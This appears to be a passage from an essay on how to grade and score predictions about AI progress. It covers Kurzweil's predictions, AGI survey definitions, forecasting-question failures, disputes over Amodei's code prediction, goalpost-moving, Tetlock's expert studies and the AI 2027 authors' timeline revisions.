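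Several objections to the graders have some merit. Kurzweil had already complained that his critics misread him, singled out his failures and didn't know how far technology had come. Readers who commented on Armstrong's results added that misunderstanding tends to lower the score, because a randomly garbled prediction is usually false. They also expected strangers to read Kurzweil less charitably than he reads himself. One reader proposed showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence for each claim and counting how many changed their minds, which would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about the wording.

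However, only a very large bias could explain the gap between 42 per cent and Kurzweil's 86. About three quarters of the verdicts that weren't "true" or "weakly true" would have to change to close it. Some might, but many of the statements were plainly wrong about the world of 2009, even without a strict reading. It is much harder to tell whether the right figure is closer to 30 per cent or 50.

The figures also depend on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the chapter the first time and 147 the second, while Armstrong counted 172. Kurzweil predicted in one passage that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader marked the first half false and the second half true. That is one hit out of two, but the passage would be a miss if it were counted as a single prediction.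 Another reader scored Kurzweil at 10 to 20 per cent, compared with Armstrong's score of at least 50, mainly because this reader required every part of a prediction to be right.

Correlated predictions make this worse, because the grader can decide how many predictions to count after seeing the result. A grader who favors the forecaster can count four linked claims as four hits if they come true and as one miss if they don't.

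Even an agreed grade would not have settled how well calibrated Kurzweil was, because the book makes flat statements without giving probabilities. The nine volunteers' results would make him look badly overconfident if he was nearly certain of each statement, but well calibrated if he privately gave each one about a 45 per cent chance.

### The 2019 grading

The gradings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 show in more detail how much judges differ. Thirty-four volunteers produced 3,078 gradings of 105 statements, and 24 of the volunteers graded every statement. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, was one of the judges. About a quarter of the gradings were "true" or "weakly true", and about half were an outright "false".

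The judges disagreed moderately overall. On a scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"), the standard deviation between judges on a single statement averaged 0.97. It would be 2 if the judges split evenly between "true" and "false", and 1.4 if they spread evenly over the five grades. They agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These concerned virtual reality and three-dimensional communication, such as the statement that a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

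The judges disagreed most about a claim that computation was "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". The standard deviation of their grades was 1.7, so many judges were near opposite ends of the scale. They disagreed second most about the claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning disks and other electromechanical parts. Solid-state memory had replaced a great many disks by 2019, but a strict reader could mark the statement false if any disks were still in use. In both cases, judges who agreed on all the facts could still have disagreed on the grade.

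"Cannot decide" was chosen most often for a statement that science now "fully recognized" the brain's many specialised regions. Some readers doubted that this was a prediction, because anatomists had known about such regions for centuries.

Kurzweil predicted that most meetings, and most dealings between teachers and students, would take place remotely. According to one reader, both predictions were false in 2019 but true in 2020, because of the pandemic. The organiser had told the judges to grade the predictions against the world of 2019. If he had told them to use the world at the time of grading, Kurzweil would have been credited with two correct predictions because of an event unrelated to his reasons for making them.

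### What counts as human-level AI

Forecasts of AGI cannot yet be checked by observation, as Kurzweil's prediction about keyboards could, and small changes in the definition of AGI move them by decades. The 2047 figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence), and others when machines could do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). The combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

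The gap of 69 years is hard to defend as a view about technology. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The gap was also large in earlier surveys. The 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put high-level machine intelligence at 2061 and full automation 122 years away, at about 2138. In 2022 the forecasts were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation.

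Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to master. Thinking of hard cases may have pushed their dates back. They may also have pictured more physical work when they read "occupations", or imagined actual adoption despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues make that last mistake when they describe the estimate for full automation as requiring economic deployment.

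Forecasts also depend on the form in which people are asked to answer. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed dates and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for dates. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecast reached 50 per cent after 34 years (about 2057), and the second group's after 17 years (about 2040). The published estimate of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers. The effect can be much larger for small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in per cent, and about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X".

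The term "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has more than one definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defines it as machines doing more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Another definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder.

The table compares the 2023 survey with three other forecasts. One comes from the 421 people who entered a survey on AI progress in 2025, as described by the research group Epoch AI. Another comes from the panel of experts covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The third is the Metaculus figure that Sarma and colleagues give for early 2026.

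| What has to happen | Who made the forecast | Median or even-odds year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| The same | Entrants in the 2025 survey | 2030 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
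| Metaculus's criteria for AGI | Metaculus users, early 2026 | about 2033 |

Definitions don't explain all the differences in the table. The 2025 entrants and the researchers answered about the same event, yet their dates are 17 years apart. Part of that gap may be due to AI progress between the two surveys, and part to who took part, since AI Digest, which organised the 2025 survey, recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions account for only some of the disagreement over timelines. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

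Readers can also miss a condition attached to a date. The expert panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40 per cent than 50, and it reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065. In the same announcement, the institute gives the full definition in the main text and a shorter one in a footnote, which sets a higher bar by replacing the 90th-percentile professional with "the top human performance".

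Sarma and colleagues separate three things people may mean when they give a date: when a capable system first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; when it is widely used in products and workplaces; and when it has a measurable effect on the economy or security. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, so scoring them against each other would mean comparing answers to different questions.

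### Careful questions that went wrong

Written resolution criteria remove much of this vagueness, though some well-drafted criteria are impossible to check. For individual milestones, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. That definition is sensible for a survey about technical progress, but if no laboratory tries the task, nobody can observe whether it was feasible.

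The 2025 survey asked more practical questions, covering five benchmarks, four categories of risk, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. Each question named a measure and had to be settled by the end of the year, but Epoch AI still reports several problems with settling the questions.

One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion from medium to high under its own safety framework. The median forecaster put the chance at 40 per cent. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the organisers had to void the question. Forecasters therefore learned nothing about their judgement, whether they had said 5 per cent or 95 per cent. The question was clearly worded, but it depended on a framework that OpenAI could change.

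OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 simple computer tasks, had a less visible problem. Its maintainers revise it continuously, and a major update in July changed most of the tasks. A tenth of the tasks also depend on live data from the web. The best score was 24.5 per cent when people made their forecasts. The organisers first recorded a result of 66.3 per cent, then resolved the question at 72.6. Part of the rise from 24.5 per cent could be due to changes in the test instead of better AI, and nobody can say exactly how much. A forecaster who correctly predicted progress on the original tasks might therefore have missed the official answer.

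Smaller mismatches affected other questions. The final score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, came from only five of them. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the starting score of about 24 per cent came from OpenAI's own testing, while the final score of 40.7 per cent came from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower results. Epoch AI's best score for the model behind the starting figure was 18.7 per cent. The gain over the year was therefore about 17 points from OpenAI's starting figure, or 22 from Epoch AI's.

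The revenue question was about annualised revenue, meaning the current rate scaled up to a year, which in a fast-growing company is well above the total for the past twelve months. Of 33 forecasters who explained their reasoning, nine clearly used the annualised figure and two the yearly total, while the other 22 were unclear. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But it doubts that either the wording or the outdated figure explains why forecasters expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached.

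One of the eleven questions was void, even though they had to remain resolvable for only a year. A single case is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but if one in eleven questions did fail each year, fewer than four in ten would still be resolvable after a decade, and timelines often run longer than that.

### Precise questions and the real disagreement

Better drafting can prevent many of these failures, but often the redrafted question asks about something different. To ask when AGI will arrive, forecasting platforms have to choose criteria that somebody can verify, and these are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' timelines shorter than those from surveys, because a narrower target is easier to reach. Someone who expects AI to meet the Metaculus criteria in 2033 may still think that machines able to do every job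 are fifty years away.

A precise date can fail to capture a disagreement in the same way. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, by 2029. Kurzweil points out that if a machine failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win the bet even though, as Kurzweil understands him, he believes such a machine is centuries away, if it is possible at all. The objection is reasonable, but it is less persuasive because Kurzweil chose the date.

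Forecasters could deal with this case by giving probabilities spread over many years. Suppose Kurzweil had given a 20 per cent chance to a first pass between 2030 and 2035, and Kapor 2 per cent. A pass in 2033 would then favour Kurzweil's forecast by 10 to 1, even though he had lost the bet.

More precise wording does not help when people agree about everything that can be measured soon. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has publicly given a median date for AGI of around 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them, according to Epoch AI, is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If both expect similar scores, a question about next year's benchmarks will not separate them, however precise it is. A question about whether high scores lead to AI that can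 do most real work would separate them, but it is much harder to write resolution criteria for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to keep the question broad by having a panel of experts decide the answer. Its AGI question resolves yes if more than half of the panel agree that AGI, as defined, exists. This avoids dependence on any one benchmark or company, but panellists are then forecasting one another's opinions as well as the technology. In late 2025 the institute corrected its account of an earlier question of this type. It had reported a 23 per cent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the experts had predicted, on average, that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. These claims are very different, because if every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose that scenario, they would all put the chance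 of a majority choosing it at zero.

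## Changing the standard after the prediction is made

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success or failure for a prediction because of how things turned out. A vague prediction allows several readings from the start, but people who would prefer a different test can reinterpret even a clear one once they know the outcome.

A few such changes can greatly alter a forecaster's record. Suppose she makes 20 predictions at 80 per cent and 12 come true. She is overconfident, and her Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always saying 50 per cent. If she persuades people that four of her eight misses were right in substance, she has 16 hits out of 20, so she looks perfectly calibrated and her score improves to 0.16. If a hostile critic instead persuades people to count four of her original 12 hits as misses, her score worsens to 0.40.

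People who expected fast progress may narrow a claim until it fits the facts or say that they were only early, while people who expected slow progress may demand a harder test once a machine has passed the first one. People can also restate a failed prediction with a later date. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor graded this as mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He was more confident this time, and the target was harder, because he defined superintelligence as smarter than any human at anything.

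### Amodei's prediction about code

The best-known recent dispute of this kind concerns Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. On 10 March 2025 he spoke about programming at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it.

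The first deadline therefore fell between June and September 2025. Amodei gave no probability for it. The 70 or 80 per cent confidence he mentioned that evening was in a different prediction, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure.

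He didn't say whose code he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read the prediction charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone. From public statements and private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code, meaning code that goes into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached about 90 per cent. If all useful code is counted, including scripts run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50.

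In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a company spokesperson put the share at 70 to 90 per cent (Nolan, 2026). Figures from outside Anthropic were much lower. Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30 per cent in April 2025, and a study published in January 2026 found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

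| What "the code" means | By September 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | False | Perhaps true by March 2026, but only on a guess |
| Merged code at Anthropic | False (about 50% in October) | 70–90% in January 2026 |
| Any useful code at Anthropic | Possibly true | Probably true by January 2026 |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Probably true | True |

On the second reading, which is generous to Amodei but still close to his words, the prediction missed its deadline and probably came true some months later. Greenblatt expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after the original statement, between December 2025 and June 2026. The January figures are consistent with that estimate but don't establish a date, because 90 per cent was the top of the spokesperson's range and neither figure came with a definition of code.

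Amodei defended the prediction three times in different terms. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, that it had happened "at least at some places".

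He has a point about the engineers. He had said in the original talk that programmers would still have work to do, so people who graded him on layoffs were grading a claim he hadn't made. In the Patel interview he listed increasingly strong claims, which were that AI writes 90 per cent of the lines of code, that it writes all of them, that it does 90 per cent of engineers' present tasks, that it does all of those tasks, and that demand for engineers falls by 90 per cent. He said his prediction was the first of these, and called it a very weak criterion.

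However, the ladder doesn't show that the prediction came true by its deadline. A share of 70 per cent falls short of 90, and "at some places" changes a claim about code in general into a claim that somebody had reached the figure. Kurzweil similarly counted a prediction that displays would be common as correct because some existed. Amodei also told Patel that he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, when it was about eleven. A listener who believed him would have put the deadline two or three months too late.

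Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. He took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months, and so a roughly 65 per cent chance that the event would happen within six. He guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. A forecaster who gave the event a 25 per cent chance would have about that advantage, because 0.75/0.35 is 2.1 and one bit is a factor of two. But neither man stated a probability in March, so Greenblatt supplied both after the deadline. Even on his figures, a single miss at 65 per cent is weak evidence of poor calibration. Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit the miss clearly.

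Some critics changed the standard too. Taylor marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. But Amodei's prediction was about the share of code AI would write, and Greenblatt graded it on that. Lines may well be a poor measure of what AI contributes. Greenblatt thinks so too, and guesses that engineers would work less than twice as fast even with AI writing 90 per cent of the code.

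A year after the talk, the technology writer John Gruber returned to the prediction in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He expected to laugh at it, but concluded that AI might well be generating 90 per cent of all new code by then, though he had no data. He objected that much of this code would never have existed without AI. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90 per cent although it has taken over none of the old work. Greenblatt's rule counts such code, provided it is the sort of thing people might have written. A rule that excluded it would give a much lower figure, and it is unclear from Amodei's original words which rule is right.

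Anthropic also made a larger prediction. It said in 2025 that it expected AI with intellectual abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, Greenblatt instead expected systems that might make research engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. He expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. Because he recorded his expectations before the outcome, whoever grades the prediction can compare them with Anthropic's. They will still have to guess how likely Anthropic thought its forecast was, which Greenblatt found unclear from its statements.

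### The AI effect

A similar, long-standing habit among sceptics, known as the AI effect, is to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once machines have it. In *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described how critics responded to each success, such as playing good draughts, by saying that it wasn't thinking. If people always reacted this way, they would never count a forecast of human-level AI as correct, or a forecast that it was far off as wrong.

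The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and not just play chess. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the next year it won a match against him. After the 1996 contest Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

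François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted that making language models larger would lead to general intelligence, published a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC in 2019. It was meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent within the organisers' limit on computing and 87.5 per cent with far more computing. The target for the organisers' main prize was 85 per cent. Chollet called this an important advance but said that passing the test did not amount to AGI. Three months later he and his colleagues released a harder version, on which the leading models scored only a few per cent.

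Neither man was necessarily cheating, because a machine's success can show that a test was a poor one. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and hardly anyone would say that human chess players do the same. Newer tests have other weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that researchers have found test material in the data used to train models. A model trained on the answers can pass without the ability the test was meant to measure.

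A sceptic who gives this reply, though, must still count a pass as evidence of general ability if they count a failure as evidence against it. Suppose the sceptic believes that a system with general ability would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time and a system without it 30 per cent of the time. A failure then favours the view that the system lacks general ability by 0.70/0.05, or 14 to 1. A pass favours the opposite view by 0.95/0.30, or about 3 to 1.

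After seeing how the machine did it, the sceptic may decide that a narrow system would pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass is then almost no evidence against the sceptic's view, but a failure favours that view by only 2 to 1. The earlier failures on the same test, which the sceptic may have been citing for years, therefore lose most of their force too. People who discard a test after a machine passes it seldom withdraw the arguments they based on those failures.

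Discarding a test doesn't cancel the prediction made about it. Hofstadter expected that a program able to beat everyone at chess would be able to do more than play chess. He was wrong, whatever the relationship between chess and intelligence, and he admitted it. Chollet's case is different because he could consistently hold that failing ARC showed a lack of general ability but passing it didn't prove general ability. He also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That condition applies to the whole series of tests, so he can replace one of them without changing his standard, but it doesn't specify how long people must fail to find such tasks before he concedes.

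In 2023 Taylor considered a prompt that language models couldn't then manage, which asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain patterns of repetition. She wrote that a model might well solve this exact prompt by 2025, but would probably still fail at something nearby that people find easy. "Something nearby" was loose enough that she could have kept looking until she found a failure. Instead, she marked her prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from models trained to reason step by step.

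### What experts say after a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such reactions among experts on world politics. From the 1980s onwards he collected their forecasts about matters such as the future of the Soviet Union, waited for the outcomes, and then asked the experts what they made of them. He called the replies of those who had been wrong belief-system defences, because they let an expert admit the forecast was wrong but keep the theory behind it. He describes the studies in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* and at greater length in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

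Some experts said they were wrong only about the timing and the event would still happen. Others said the predicted event had almost happened. They argued, for example, that the plotters who tried to seize power in Moscow in 1991 had nearly kept the Soviet Union together. A third group blamed an outside shock that no theory of politics could have been expected to include. Others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it.

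Any of these can be true. Tetlock's evidence that they were often excuses is who used them and when. Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts claimed near misses for themselves but not for others. Yet if some failed predictions almost succeeded, some successful ones must almost have failed, so an expert who wants credit for near misses should give up some credit for narrow successes.

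Tetlock also tried accepting experts' excuses for failed predictions. He adjusted the scores to give partial credit for predictions that had nearly come true, and made other allowances the experts might claim. He had found that "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who draw on many. The adjustments did not close the gap between them, as they should have if the hedgehogs had simply been unlucky or a little early.

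In another set of studies he asked experts before the event how likely it was if their own view of the world was right, how likely it was if a rival view was right, and how much confidence they had in their own view. Bayes's rule then gives the amount by which each outcome should change their minds. Take an expert who is 50 per cent confident in her view, and who gives an event an 80 per cent chance on that view and 20 per cent on her rival's. If it doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to:

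(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20

Experts who had been wrong generally changed their views much less than their own probabilities implied they should, and Collins notes that in some exercises hedgehogs, the experts who rely on one big idea, moved in the opposite direction. Many also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, which is hindsight bias. An expert who gave an event an 80 per cent chance of happening by a certain date may later say that it "is only late", but this defence changes her forecast after the fact. If her theory allowed for long delays, it should have implied a lower chance by that date.

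All four defences have counterparts in arguments about AI. An investor who expected AGI by 2026 could blame a shortage of chips, and a researcher could point to a system that is close to AGI. The right-mistake defence is especially tempting for people who warn of danger, because a society that prepares too early usually loses less than one that prepares too late. That can be an excellent reason to act on a 10 per cent chance, but it doesn't justify stating the chance as 60 per cent, just as fear of complaints didn't justify the Salt Lake City forecasters in overstating the chance of rain. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. A scenario can be useful for planning even if it is unlikely, but an author who offers it on those terms can't claim a forecasting success if it comes true.

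### A Millennium Prize problem, eleven months late

The defense that a forecast was only early is the hardest of these to judge, because in a fast-moving field it will often be partly true. A forecast from 2024 provides an unusually clean test. The AI developer Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that an o-series model, one of the reasoning models OpenAI had begun releasing that September, would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous math problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. Taylor graded the forecast false.

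On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The newsletter Understanding AI reported this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

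McLau's forecast is still a miss on its original terms, because it named a kind of model and a year, and both were wrong. Its Brier score is 0.36, and the outcome favours a rival forecast of 5 per cent by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. The delay wasn't trivial either, since McLau had allowed at most about 16 months from the time of writing and the proof took at least 22.

Still, the person who said 5 per cent didn't necessarily understand AI and mathematics better. That depends largely on what each of them expected for 2026, which we can't tell from a forecast about 2025. Suppose an optimist had given a 60 per cent chance that anyone's model would produce a solution by the end of 2025 and 90 per cent by the end of 2026, while a sceptic had given 5 and 10 per cent. The optimist would have put 30 per cent on a first solution in 2026, and the sceptic 5 per cent. The actual outcome, a first solution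 in 2026, would then favour the optimist by 6 to 1, despite the miss in 2025.

| | Optimist | Sceptic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution in 2025 | 40% | 95% | 2.4 to 1 for the sceptic |
| Solution in 2026, given none in 2025 | 75% | about 5% | 14 to 1 for the optimist |
| Both together | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 for the optimist |

So someone can legitimately claim to have been "only early" if they put a good deal of probability on the following years and said so at the time. The figures for 2026 in this example are invented, and McLau's post contained none. A sceptic who had put 5 per cent on a solution in 2025 and 50 per cent on a first solution in 2026 would have beaten the optimist over the two years together, by 5 to 3. The proof is a reason to take short timelines in mathematics more seriously, but without dated probabilities for later years it can't be added to McLau's score.

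### Revising a forecast in the open

A forecaster who learns something should issue a new forecast. This differs from moving the goalposts because an honest forecaster leaves the old forecast on the record, to be scored on its original terms, and enters the new one separately with its own date and definition.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027, is a fairly good example. By late 2025 its authors were publicly giving later dates, and newspapers reported that they had postponed the end of the world. They replied in January 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists what two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had said since 2018. The table gives some of their median dates for AGI.

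| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither man's median was 2027 when the scenario appeared. They say that 2027 was their mode, the likeliest year, and that several newspapers compared it with a later median. A forecast's mode and median can be far apart. Someone might give AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 15 per cent in 2027, 13 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent. A journalist who compared last year's mode with this year's median would report a three-year delay although the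 forecast hadn't changed.

The forecasters accept part of the blame because they had not prominently reported their old medians or their new mode. They also distinguished between median and mode less firmly than this account suggests. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they had tried to describe what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. The past forecasts on the list also don't all concern the same question. Kokotajlo's figure for 2018 is a guess based on the 30 per cent chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040, and one of his later entries is about the automation of remote jobs.

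Still, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years in the nine months after publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Some drift is to be expected from an honest forecaster, even though dates that keep moving later can look like an excuse. If AGI had a constant 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the median date would always be between six and seven years away, so it would move a year later with every year that AGI did not arrive. Kokotajlo's moved faster than that, so he must also have learned something that made him expect slower progress. But a forecaster cannot honestly say "probably next year" every year and treat each miss as only a postponement.

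Revising forecasts in both directions is a sounder sign of honesty. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

The older forecasts can still be scored despite these revisions. Kokotajlo's median of 2027, which he held from late 2022 until early 2025, can be checked at the end of 2027. The result will tell us little by itself, because a forecast of 50 per cent scores the same whichever way it turns out. The scenario's more specific claims are a better test, and in early 2026 the forecasters graded their own claims about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* reports that measurable progress had gone at about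 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a change the scenario expected to take a year would take about a year and a half. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, but the forecasters chose the lower figure because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important. They also conceded that the leading American company's advantage was at most two months, not the three to nine they had predicted, and that one prediction they counted as correct was already true when they published it.

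By mid-2026 their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the authors had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. They also wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure of public concern about AI, which was their largest error. Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating how fast things are moving now, but judging how well the authors forecast requires putting those predictions back and keeping the original measure of public concern.

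The same update changed what the forecasts mean. From then on, the group's dates assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it down. The group announced the change, saying that such forecasts are more informative. It also means that the new forecasts won't count as wrong if governments intervene and the date passes. The older forecasts are harder to score. The group's published notes had implied that those forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the group admits that it hadn't thought much about this and that some members had assumed the opposite. A reader who relies on the notes has to score the older forecasts against what actually happens, even if governments intervene.

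## Predictions that take decades to come due, or never can

Most of Kokotajlo's dates will arrive within a few years. Many other forecasts about AI can't be scored until the second half of the century, and some never can be. Sarma and colleagues put the lack of resolved AGI forecasts first among the reasons calibration on AGI is hard to assess. They add that people who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may not be on long-term, vague ones, and they rate predictions of a specific year among the least robust signals available. Language models drafted most of their report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

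Muehlhauser points out that long forecasts in general are also slow to study, because a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years. Even for the best-known long-range forecasting exercises, he found no sign that the organisers or funders went back to check the forecasts. People who do check may not find the figures they need. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who checked it for Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them gave figures for people aged 15 and over, not 14 and over.

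### What a year without AGI shows

Waiting provides a little evidence before a forecast comes due. Suppose that Fay thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 13 per cent, which puts her median five years away. Gus also thinks the chance is constant, but he puts it at 3.4 per cent, so his median is 20 years away. The probability of still having no AGI after t years is 2^(−t/5) for Fay and 2^(−t/20) for Gus. Each year without AGI is evidence for Gus, and after t years it amounts to:

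t/5 − t/20 = 0.15t bits

After three years that is 0.45 bits, or about 1.4 to 1 (0.90 against 0.66). After ten years it is 1.5 bits, or 2.8 to 1.

If AGI arrives, the comparison changes. Fay always thinks it four times as likely as Gus does to arrive in the next moment, but she also thinks it less likely to take as long as it did. An arrival after exactly t years therefore favours her by a ratio of 4 × 2^(−0.15t) to 1, which is about 2.9 to 1 after three years.

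| Years from now | If AGI hasn't arrived | If AGI arrives at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 for Gus | 3.6 to 1 for Fay |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 for Gus | 2.9 to 1 for Fay |
| 5 | 1.7 to 1 for Gus | 2.4 to 1 for Fay |
| 10 | 2.8 to 1 for Gus | 1.4 to 1 for Fay |
| 20 | 8 to 1 for Gus | 2 to 1 for Gus |

None of these ratios is large. Even an immediate arrival would favour Fay by only 4 to 1, or two bits, which is not enough to settle which of the two was the better forecaster.

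Until AGI arrives, though, Gus's record will look better, whichever of them is right. Even if Fay's figures are correct, there is a 66 per cent chance that three years will pass without AGI and she will look like the worse forecaster.

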